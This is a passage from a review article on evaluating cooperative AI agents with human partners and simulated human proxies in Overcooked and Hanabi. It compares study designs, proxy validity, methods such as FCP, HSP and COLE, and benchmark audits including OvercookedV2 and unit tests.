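where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ is between 0.1 and 0.3. With this penalty, the proxies scored zero in less than 1 percent of games. When the researchers removed it, the agents no longer worked well with the proxies or the clones.

To check that the proxies still played like people, the researchers gave them held-out human games and asked for the next move. The two-player proxies predicted 63 percent of moves correctly and the three-player proxies 43 or 44 percent, at most 8 percentage points below the clones where the paper gives the difference. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. In two-player games they hinted on 45 and 48 percent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 percent in the human data.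 But all of these checks rely on recordings or clones. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between proxies and people to future work, and call them the ultimate validation. (A related 2022 paper, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), did test agents trained on human data with real players, and they outperformed human experts at playing with strangers.)

The recordings also over-represent successful play. The lowest score among the 147,621 games is 1, so they appear to exclude games in which a team lost all its lives. The bias is stronger in the games released to entrants. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that none of the two-player games in that release scored below 13 and that their average score is 23.45, compared with 18.52 in a separate collection from the same site.

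Entrants receive 3,079 games, about 2 percent of the full collection, because the challenge is meant to reward methods that need little human data. The proxies stay on the organisers' server so that entrants cannot train against them. Each entrant registers the experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves.

The first results show how hard it is to learn from so few games. (Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning.)

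| Method | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Same recipe as the proxies | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | No Hanabi training | 9.91 | 14.62 |
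| Behaviour cloning | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Proxies with each other* | *Full collection* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-belief learning, which trains an agent to play without relying on arbitrary conventions, used no human games and had the best two-player score. The best response to a clone, Carroll and colleagues' human-aware method, came second with two players but did much worse with three. When the researchers trained it on the full collection, it scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, so the shortage of data explains much of its weakness. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting and scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. It is too old to show what current models can do.

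### What a proxy leaves out

Behaviour cloning fits a single policy to all the recorded players. Suppose half of them circle a kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise. When the current situation does not show which group a player belongs to, the clone chooses each direction about half the time, so it may start one way and then turn back. An agent that plays well with this clone may still work badly with either kind of player.

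A proxy also cannot learn a partner's habits the way a person does. The Overcooked proxy chooses each action from the current situation alone. The Hanabi proxies take the history of the game as input and can respond when a partner makes an unexpected move, but their weights are fixed and they start each new game with no memory of the last one. A person who plays ten games with the same agent would probably learn what its hints mean.

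Researchers are trying to build more varied imitations. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents MIMIC, which uses a form of inner speech to steer an imitation model. On Cramped Room, MIMIC scored 151.8 with a human proxy, while plain behaviour cloning scored 115.8. The higher score with a proxy is weak evidence that MIMIC would make a better substitute for a person.

### Do simulated partners and people rank agents alike?

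A proxy that does not behave exactly like a person may still be useful if it ranks agents in the same order as people would. ZSC-Eval checked this for five training methods on two layouts, using the scores from its human study. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The result ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. The figures in brackets are recalculated from the published ranks after removing self-play, which came last in every ranking and so makes any two of them look more alike.

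| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 (0.80) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Human proxy | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.20) |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 (0.40) | 0.10 (−0.80) |

All three kinds of partner identified the worst method. On Counter Circuit, self-play partners ranked the other four in nearly the reverse of the human order, and the human proxy was also of little use. ZSC-Eval's partners matched the human order best, but the test covered only five methods. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 would reach a correlation of 0.90 or more with the human order, so a random order has about a 4 percent chance of doing so on a given layout.

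In two 2026 studies, the researchers' own new method came first both in simulation and with people. Kang and colleagues' method came first on all five original Overcooked layouts, both with human proxies and with 40 people. Zhang and colleagues' method, which varies the kitchen as well as the partner during training, had the highest average score in cross-play, with human proxies and with 73 people, although the people played on only two layouts. These results suggest that proxies can detect a large improvement, but they provide little evidence about whether proxies can correctly rank methods that perform similarly.

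### Language models as partners

Prompting a language model to behave in different ways might supply varied partners without any recordings. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini to play Overcooked as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner. Averaged over personalities, layouts and team sizes, their method scored 186.9 with these partners, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, which uses a generative model to produce training partners, and 133.7 for MEP.

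They also tested the three methods with ten people on a two-player layout called Pipeline. Their method again came first, scoring 251.4, but MEP (217.0) and GAMMA (173.7) swapped places. That change may have nothing to do with the partners, because the earlier ranking averaged results over many settings. Comparing results on Pipeline alone is fairer. Their method beat MEP there by 107 percent with language-model partners and by 16 percent with people, so the simulated tests had the same winner but greatly overstated its lead.

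Language models can adjust to a partner during a game, but people may notice a difference from human partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with another person or with GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made the exchanges shorter and more accurate than the default prompt did. People still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey.

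The largest comparisons come from customer-service tasks, where a language model plays the customer and an AI agent tries to help. The tasks involve conversation rather than joint physical work, but the simulated person has the same role in the test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models behaved more alike than people did. They also volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds.

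*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. A single correction factor would not fix these errors. The usual checks on a simulator can also miss a serious bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of checks detected the bias.

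## Tests with human partners

Designers decide how a simulated partner will behave, but human partners bring habits that nobody planned for. They learn from one round to the next, lose interest and form opinions about the agent. These behaviors make a study with people more realistic, but its results can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the agents.

### Designing a live study

A study can have each person play with one agent or with several. Carroll and colleagues gave each of their 60 participants a single agent, so any difference in skill between the three groups of people could affect the comparison. Most later Overcooked studies have let the same person play with several agents. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores with an agent and ρ the correlation between one person's scores with two agents. If n people play with one agent and n other people play with another,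 the standard error of the difference between the average scores is σ√(2/n). If the same n people play with both, it is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). For illustration, if σ = 40 points, n = 20 and ρ = 0.6, the standard error falls from 12.6 points to 8.0, and the study needs 20 people instead of 40.

The drawback is that each round affects the next. People get better at the controls, which favours whichever agent comes last. They may also learn to step aside for a stubborn agent and then do the same for its successor. To reduce the effect of practice, researchers include a practice round and either randomise the order of the agents or counterbalance it, so each agent comes early and late about equally often. Habits that people pick up from one agent can still change how they play with another.

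Researchers also hide which method trained each agent, so that participants cannot favour the one they think should win. Participants still need to tell the agents apart to compare them, so in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents chef's hats of different colours. Participants in such studies usually know that they are playing with an AI.

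Game speed matters because a program, unlike a person, can act at every timestep. In earlier trials for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that people felt uncomfortable with a much faster agent and could add little to the score, so the researchers made the agent wait seven timesteps before each action. Without such a limit, a high team score may only mean that the agent cooks well alone.

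Payment can change how hard people try. Li and colleagues paid each participant 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each layout on which they reached a target score with either of two agents. Participants who reached the target in the first game on a layout could earn nothing more in the second. The order of the agents was random, so this should not have favoured either agent, but it may have made the scores noisier.

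Exclusions are riskier when they depend on the answers the study collects. Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and dropped 18, or 12 percent, because their questionnaires were incomplete or had answers such as zero for every question. The scale ran from 1 to 7, so a row of zeros probably means the person skipped the questions. But the same rule could remove people who disliked every agent. A rule set before data collection, such as "exclude anyone who leaves a question blank", avoids that doubt.

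Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as one observation. The 2019 study apparently treated each round as independent. If each person plays m rounds with an agent and r is the correlation between those rounds, then N rounds estimate the agent's average score about as precisely as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent rounds would. For example, if r is 0.3, 400 rounds from 100 people who play four each are equivalent to about 210 independent rounds. Researchers also need more than one training run per method. If every participant plays with the same trained copy, a method can look better than it is because that run was lucky, however many people take part. Kang and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing the agents in their human study from five training runs per method.

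### Partners of different skill and taste

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) was an attempt to train agents with saved copies of self-play agents instead of human recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different seeds and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that earned half the final reward and the finished agent. Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right. The FCP agent then trains with all 96 partners, whose policies stay fixed, so it has to adapt to them.

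Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two rounds, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly, on a five-point scale. Besides FCP, the agents came from self-play, from population play (in which 32 agents train together), from the human-aware method of Carroll and colleagues, and from a version of FCP without the early copies.

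People delivered the most soups with the FCP agent. Its average lead across layouts was significant over every other agent (p < .001), and it did at least as well as the others on each layout. This performance depended on training with early copies of its partners as well as finished agents. In simulation, the FCP agent averaged 10.6 deliveries with a human proxy, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished agents alone. When it was tested with untrained partners, the same change in training lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent trained only with experts seems unable to work well with beginners, and many participants in these studies are beginners.

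In the recordings, people stood still most of the time, which self-play agents rarely see in training. The FCP agent moved in 35 percent of timesteps, more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination, and Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it got stuck less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed stuck until the person moved out of the way.

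The comparison with the human-aware method is less convincing. Strouse and colleagues collected only five recordings per layout, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of the data to train the model that imitated a human partner. They report that their imitation models performed comparably to the earlier ones, but more data might still have made the human-aware agent stronger. The study shows that FCP can beat an agent trained on a few human games, but not how much a large collection of games would help that agent.

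Yu and colleagues found a different weakness in FCP. Its training partners vary in skill and habits, but they all learn from the game's own reward, and a person may want something else. The researchers illustrate this with Distant Tomato, a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup but earn nothing for a mixture. The tomatoes are further away, so every FCP training partner learned to cook onions. When a person starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent puts onions in the same pot and ruins the soup.

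Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains partners with their own preferences. One player receives a hidden reward for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, while the other trains on the ordinary reward. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. The proof does not cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent. The researchers chose hidden rewards at random, trained 36 partners and kept the 18 that differed most. They added 18 partners from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which pursue the ordinary reward. The final agent trains with both groups.

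Before the human study, the researchers tested HSP with scripted partners that had odd preferences. With a partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 277.9 on Distant Tomato, while its three rivals scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. On Counter Circuit, with a partner that kept leaving onions on the counters, HSP scored 107.5 and the best rival 88.9. With the same script on Coordination Ring, HSP scored 121.2, slightly below MEP's 124.0. The researchers kept the scripted partners out of HSP's training set, but HSP was designed for partners of this kind. The tests therefore show that HSP works as intended, but not how often people need it.

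The human study had 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30, and over 90 percent had never played Overcooked. Yu and colleagues assigned 12 people to each of five layouts. In the first stage, people played with four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked them by helpfulness. In the second, they tried to score as highly as possible in 24 games, six with each agent. The table gives the average scores from the second stage when the agent took the first player's position. TrajDi is another method that trains an agent with a varied set of partners.

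| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 339.3 | 329.7 | 329.0 | 336.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 185.0 | 193.3 | 184.7 | 185.5 |
| Counter Circuit | 127.7 | 136.9 | 112.6 | 158.0 |
| Distant Tomato | 351.3 | 341.9 | 327.1 | 331.6 |
| Many Orders | 312.4 | 322.0 | 312.9 | 384.3 |

HSP had a clear lead on two layouts. On Counter Circuit, it led by about one soup per game, and the HSP agent was better at passing onions across the counter. On Many Orders, which has three pots, the HSP agent collected an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot. The other agents collected about two or fewer from it and often ignored that pot even when their human partner tried to use it.

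The result in Distant Tomato is more surprising. HSP did not score highest there, although Yu and colleagues had used this kitchen to explain why HSP was needed. Participants still commonly agreed that it was the best partner. The two stages of the study may explain this. People who want points can go along with an agent that insists on onions and lose nothing, because onion soup is the better plan, but people who are free to do as they like notice that the agent spoils their tomato soup. Yu and colleagues treat participants' opinions as their main measure for this reason. Scores alone would not have shown HSP's benefit in this kitchen.

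In the free-play rankings, people strongly preferred HSP on every layout except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. Preference for agent A over agent B is the share of people who ranked A higher minus the share who ranked B higher. With 12 people per layout, one person reversing their ranking changes this number by 2/12, or about 17 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence of a real preference.

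### Adaptable or predictable

While HSP tries to vary the training partners, COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning) concentrates on the partners that an agent fails to work with. Li and colleagues argue that an agent's average score with its training population can rise while some partners remain as hard to work with as before. COLE adds agents to the population one at a time. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit among the members of a group, to find the partners that cooperate badly with the rest, and trains each new agent with these more often. In the version tested with people, one quarter of the training games were self-play and three quarters were with partners chosen this way.

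The 130 students in the final sample each played five pairs of one-minute games, one pair on each of the original layouts. In each pair, they played once with COLE and once with a rival agent, and each student had the same rival throughout. The rivals were self-play, population-based training (PBT), FCP and MEP. After every game, participants rated the agent's teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. At the end, they compared the two agents directly. The table gives the average answers, where 1 is a strong preference for COLE and 0.5 is no preference.

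| Question | Self-play | PBT | FCP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent cooperates more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer playing with? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues interpret values above 0.8 as a belief that COLE has more than an 80 percent chance of doing better. This is a mistake, because the answers measure how strongly people preferred an agent, not probabilities. If the researchers rescaled the seven-point answers linearly to run from 0 to 1, 0.60 corresponds to 4.6 on the original scale, where 4 is neutral. People therefore liked COLE much better than self-play but only slightly better than MEP.

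COLE had the best scores and ratings on Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. On Cramped Room, people rated all the agents except self-play about equally. On Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better than COLE. Li and colleagues found from the recordings that the MEP agent always went round the loop anticlockwise, so people quickly learned to adapt to it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more conflicts with a person who was also trying to adapt.

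The researchers call the high ratings for MEP a misconception, because its fixed strategy does badly with simulated partners that cannot adapt. But the participants were rating MEP as a partner for themselves, and they scored higher with it. Yu and colleagues also found that people ranked MEP first on Coordination Ring, where it had the highest average in the table above. A fixed strategy is a problem when the partner's strategy is different and also fixed. A person can see what the agent does and adapt to it, so they may find a fixed agent easier to work with than one that keeps adjusting.

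Kang and colleagues create varied training partners with a method they call state blocking. They pick a situation in the game and penalise the partner for getting close to it, so the partner has to find another way to do the task. If the situation involves a particular spot in the kitchen, for example, the partner learns a different route. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, using the ordinary reward. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would produce a useless partner, so the method chooses such situations less often as training goes on.

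In their human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute rounds, one with each of seven methods on each of the five original layouts. The researchers hid the methods' names and counterbalanced the order. State blocking had the best scores on all five layouts. Averaged over the layouts, it also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination. The researchers report p < .01 for the collisions and ratings, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank.

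The number of collisions per delivery depends partly on the score. Suppose two agents each get in a person's way 12 times, but one pair delivers six soups and the other delivers four. The first pair has two collisions per delivery and the second has three, although the agents were equally obstructive. Collisions per minute would measure obstruction separately from the score. The comparison may also favour state blocking because the researchers chose two of its settings separately for each layout but list a single set of method-specific settings for each rival.

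### When scores and opinions disagree

People sometimes prefer one agent to another that earns the same score. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with the human-aware agent as with the population-play agent, but they significantly preferred the human-aware agent (p = .003). Such preferences matter outside the laboratory because people can stop using an agent they dislike working with.

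The best-known example comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players depend on each other's hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared SmartBot, a rule-based program, with an agent trained by other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues. The participants did not know which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork.

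A likely explanation is that people could understand SmartBot's hints. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), SmartBot uses common human conventions. Other-play helps an agent cooperate with unfamiliar partners but does not teach it what human players usually mean, so a person may have to guess why the agent gave a hint, or watch it ignore one of their own. Two games can end with the same score even if one was much more frustrating.

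The same pattern appears in the wider literature on Hanabi. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that rule-based agents had fallen slightly behind learned ones in performance, but that people still considered them better teammates. Neither kind matched human partners. The best average score for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15, compared with 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live.

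Social psychologists describe such judgements in terms of warmth, which is how well-meaning someone seems, and competence, which is how capable they seem of acting on their intentions. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) applied this distinction to AI agents in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They had 501 people play Coins, a game in which a player can gain at the partner's expense. Perceived warmth and perceived competence both helped predict which agents people preferred, even after accounting for how well the agents performed. When people could choose between playing the next round with the same agent and playing alone, their impressions again predicted the choice better than performance did. Warmth may matter less in Overcooked, where an agent has no chance to be selfish because both players always receive the same reward.

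Fluency, a narrower idea from research on robots that work alongside people, is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. In *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Guy Hoffman describes four measures that need no questionnaire. Human idle time is the share of the task during which the person is inactive. If a person spends 15 seconds of a one-minute round waiting for the agent to put an onion on the counter, their idle time is 25 percent. Robot idle time is the same measure for the robot. Concurrent activity is the share of the task during which both are active. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next. These measures need careful interpretation in Overcooked, where people often stand still because the game is too fast for them.

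Overcooked studies use "fluency" for things other than Hoffman's timing measures. Li and colleagues took most of their questions from Hoffman's questionnaires and asked people which of two agents cooperated more fluently. Kang and colleagues measured "coordination fluency" by asking people to rate the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. An agent could score well on one of these and badly on Hoffman's timing measures, for instance if it stays out of the way and leaves the person to do most of the work.

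Ratings are also hard to interpret without something to compare them with. A score of 5 out of 7 could mean that the agent is nearly as good as a human partner, or that people are rating it politely. One solution is to have participants rate a human partner too. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops new scales for how cooperative a partner seems, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The communication-game study with GPT-5 also included human partners. Without them, the researchers would have seen the gain from better prompting but missed the remaining gap between GPT-5 and humans. It also helps to know how people rate a useless partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* includes a bot that plays random legal moves among the agents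 for its human experiments.

### Comparing the studies

The five Overcooked studies differ in almost every part of their design. The last column of the table shows how many people contributed to one agent's score on one layout.

| Study | Participants | Agents each person met | Scored rounds per person | People per agent and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 crowd workers | 1 | 5 | About 20 before exclusions |
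| Strouse and colleagues | 114 crowd workers | Several | 20 | Varied with the random sequence |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 volunteers | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | 130 students | 2 | 10 | About 32 for each rival |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 people | 7 | 35 | 40 |

Comparisons between agents on the same layout within one study are the most reliable, because the agents faced the same conditions. Scores from different studies cannot be ranked together. A one-minute round was 300 timesteps for Strouse and colleagues but about 400 for Li and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues slowed their agents down. Strouse and colleagues count deliveries instead of points. Kang and colleagues divide each score by the score self-play agents earn on that layout when paired with copies of themselves, so a result of 0.5 means 79 points on Counter Circuit and 250 on Asymmetric Advantages.

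Each team trains its own version of a method, so agents trained with the same method differ between studies. When Yu and colleagues trained FCP for Coordination Ring and tested it with the human proxy from 2019, it scored about 161 in either position. The best results they could find in earlier papers, for any method, were 92.7 in one position and 107.3 in the other. Better training of an existing method therefore raised the score by at least 50 percent, more than most new methods gain over the methods they are compared with. In all four of the later studies, the researchers' own method performed best overall. That may well reflect real progress, but researchers also know their own method best and may find it easier to get good results from it.

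Preferences can conflict between studies too. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred FCP to population play. In the COLE study, people preferred COLE to FCP by 0.85 and to PBT by 0.70, which suggests that they liked FCP less than PBT. No participant in that study played with both FCP and PBT, and the two groups had only about 32 people each. The two research teams also trained their populations differently. This is weak evidence against FCP, but it shows that a preference found in one study may not carry over to another team's agents.

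It would help if more studies measured how well people play together under the same conditions as human-AI teams. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did so when testing CoMeDi, a method that looks for training partners whose conventions are incompatible with one another. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only method to do better (p = .045). Because the p-value is close to the usual limit of .05, the evidence that CoMeDi exceeds human performance is less secure than the evidence that it beats weaker agents. Still, the human baseline lets readers judge whether the best agent is any good, which they can't do from a ranking of agents alone.

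Studies with more people can detect smaller differences. Suppose n people each play with two agents, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The true average difference has to be at least roughly 2.8s/√n for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. If s is 30 points, a study with 12 people per layout can reliably detect a difference of about 24 points, a little more than one soup, and a study with 40 people can detect about 13. HSP's lead of 21 points over MEP on Counter Circuit is just below what 12 people can reliably detect. A study of that size could easily miss a real lead, and leads that reach significance are likely to be overestimates.

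More participants of the same kind would not make the results apply to everybody. Crowd workers are used to short computer tasks, and the students and volunteers were mostly young. Most had little experience of the game. Of the 130 students, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven called themselves experts. Such a sample suits a test of how agents play with beginners, but we can learn little from it about experts, older people or anyone who finds a keyboard difficult. The participants also had very little time to get to know their partners. Those in the COLE study spent five minutes in scored games with each agent, and those in the state-blocking study spent five minutes with each method, in rounds mixed with those of the other methods. An agent with odd but consistent habits might do much better if people had a week to get used to it.

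## Audits of what Overcooked scores measure

Researchers who train cooperative agents usually compare methods by their scores in the Overcooked kitchens. A few have examined the benchmark itself, asking why agents fail there with new partners and what an average score can fail to show.

### Unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from poor state coverage rather than a failure to coordinate. In self-play, an agent meets only the situations that it and its copy create. A new partner leads it into other situations, where it may do nothing useful even though the two players don't disagree about how to cook.

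When people played Cramped Room with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, the agents stopped making progress if the person left dishes on several counters. They stood in a corner, or kept putting an onion on a counter and picking it up again, even though another soup was still possible and they could perform every step.

Two agents that have learned to walk round Coordination Ring in opposite directions have a different problem: their conventions clash. It is unclear from a low cross-play score which problem caused it, because a partner coming the wrong way round the loop is also unfamiliar. Gessler and colleagues use a small guessing game to show how misleading the score can be. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so Bob can always name the animal by checking whether the bulb's number is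 even or odd, and the players need no convention. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed when paired with one another, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

### The state-coverage experiment

To separate the two causes in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues exposed agents to a wider range of states without training them together. They trained ten agents from different seeds. At ten points during training, every pair played some games, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each agent then resumed self-play, starting its games from states drawn at random from this collection. A second set of ten agents trained in the usual way for the same number of timesteps. The table gives the average scores.

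| Layout | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five layouts had no gap. On the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply, and no pair still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar states and is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. They add that both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has information to share with the other.

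The added states removed 87 percent of the gap on Forced Coordination, but only 58 percent on Counter Circuit and 40 percent on Coordination Ring, so the paper's description of the gap as "nearly closed" is too strong. The last two kitchens are loops, where the direction of travel is a real convention. Some of the remaining gap may have another cause, since some agents on Coordination Ring found a faster strategy worth about 300 points and others did not. Cross-play there also reached 93 percent of what ordinary agents earn with their own copies. Still, the experiment doesn't rule out a clash of conventions in the loops.

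Another weakness of the design is that all ten agents drew their starting states from one collection, produced by their own games. Under the strict definition of zero-shot coordination, neither agent may see any record of the other's behaviour, but these agents saw a partial one. The shared states may also have pushed them towards the same habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that cross-play scores will be high if every seed learns the same strategy, such as always going clockwise. They therefore also paired their agents with agents trained by other methods. Gessler and colleagues paired the agents trained with added states only with one another, so we can't tell how these agents would do with partners from outside the group.

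The size of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores also depends on how researchers train their agents. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues found a gap of 2 points, while Kang and colleagues report self-play agents that scored 253 with their own copies and 187 in cross-play. Both teams found high cross-play scores on Asymmetric Advantages, so that layout, at least, seems to be a poor test of how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

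### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues' replacement gives players something to communicate. It can have several ingredients and recipes, and an indicator shows the current recipe only to players nearby. In the experiments, each player could see two cells in every direction. The recipe and starting positions are random, because otherwise the agents could memorise a fixed sequence of moves and hiding information from them would make no difference. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so players gain nothing on average by guessing.

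The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the player who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner, for a small point penalty. The game fixes what the button means, so a stranger can rely on it. Demo Cook has no button, so the partner has to work out the recipe from the ingredients the informed player puts in the pot. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the players must agree on a signal while they play.

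Suppose a game of this last type has two recipes, onion soup and broccoli soup. Alice can see the indicator, and Bob does the cooking. Alice might stand at the left end of a counter to signal onions and at the right end to signal broccoli. Bob has never met her, so the first time she goes left he can only guess. He cooks and delivers onion soup, and the game shows whether the delivery was correct. If it was, both players know that left means onions, and if not, Bob knows it means broccoli. He can follow her signals from then on.

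If there is time for eight deliveries (an invented number), a pair that learns this way has an expected score of 0 on the first and 20 on each of the other seven, or 140 in total. Two agents with fixed codes earn 160 if their codes match, but lose 160 if the codes are opposite, because all eight dishes are wrong. Any fixed code could be the opposite of a stranger's, so the agent has to learn during the game.

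Gessler and colleagues tested four methods on these layouts, after adding memory to the agents and modifying their network. The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with added states | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
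| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Eleven of these 24 results are below 0, the score a pair would get by delivering nothing. The self-play agents had learned the game well enough to earn 145 with their own copies on the simple Test-Time Protocol layout, but in cross-play there they delivered about four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. Recordings show them using private codes, such as an ingredient on the middle counter, and stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong soup when the partner used a different code.

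Added states helped much less here than in the original kitchens, except on the simple Demo Cook layout, where they tripled the cross-play score. Poor state coverage therefore still explains much of the failure on that layout. The low scores for FCP are weak evidence against the method, because each FCP agent trained with copies of only eight self-play agents, compared with 32 in the study by Strouse and colleagues. Gessler and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, which they expect to do well when the button is available.

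### Unit tests for particular situations

Four years earlier, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had looked for unfamiliar situations directly. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer checks that a piece of code gives the right output for a given input. Their tests put an agent in a specific kitchen situation and check whether it does the obviously right thing within a time limit.

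The suite has ten kinds of situation in three groups. Some test the agent's response to the state of the kitchen, such as whether it picks up an onion it needs from a counter. Others test its response to the partner, such as whether it moves aside when it blocks someone carrying a soup. The third group requires memory. For example, the agent should take over all the work if its partner has stopped playing, but it has to watch for a while to notice that the partner has stopped. Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation for four new layouts, ran each test 50 times and used the share of successes as the score.

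They compared these scores with the average reward that agents earned with 20 simulated people. Ten were behaviour-cloned models. The other ten were planners that had human-like habits, such as pausing to think, and chose tasks partly by guessing what their partner was doing. The researchers also ran the tests on both kinds of simulated people, with the following results.

| Human model | Average reward | Kitchen tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
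|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best behaviour-cloned model | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner fitted to human data | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The two models' rewards differ by 8 percent, but the planner passed nearly four times as many of the kitchen tests. A researcher who saw only the rewards would think the models were about equally good. The result also matters for the human proxies used throughout Overcooked research. Most of these are behaviour-cloned, and in unusual situations they often fail to do what any person would.

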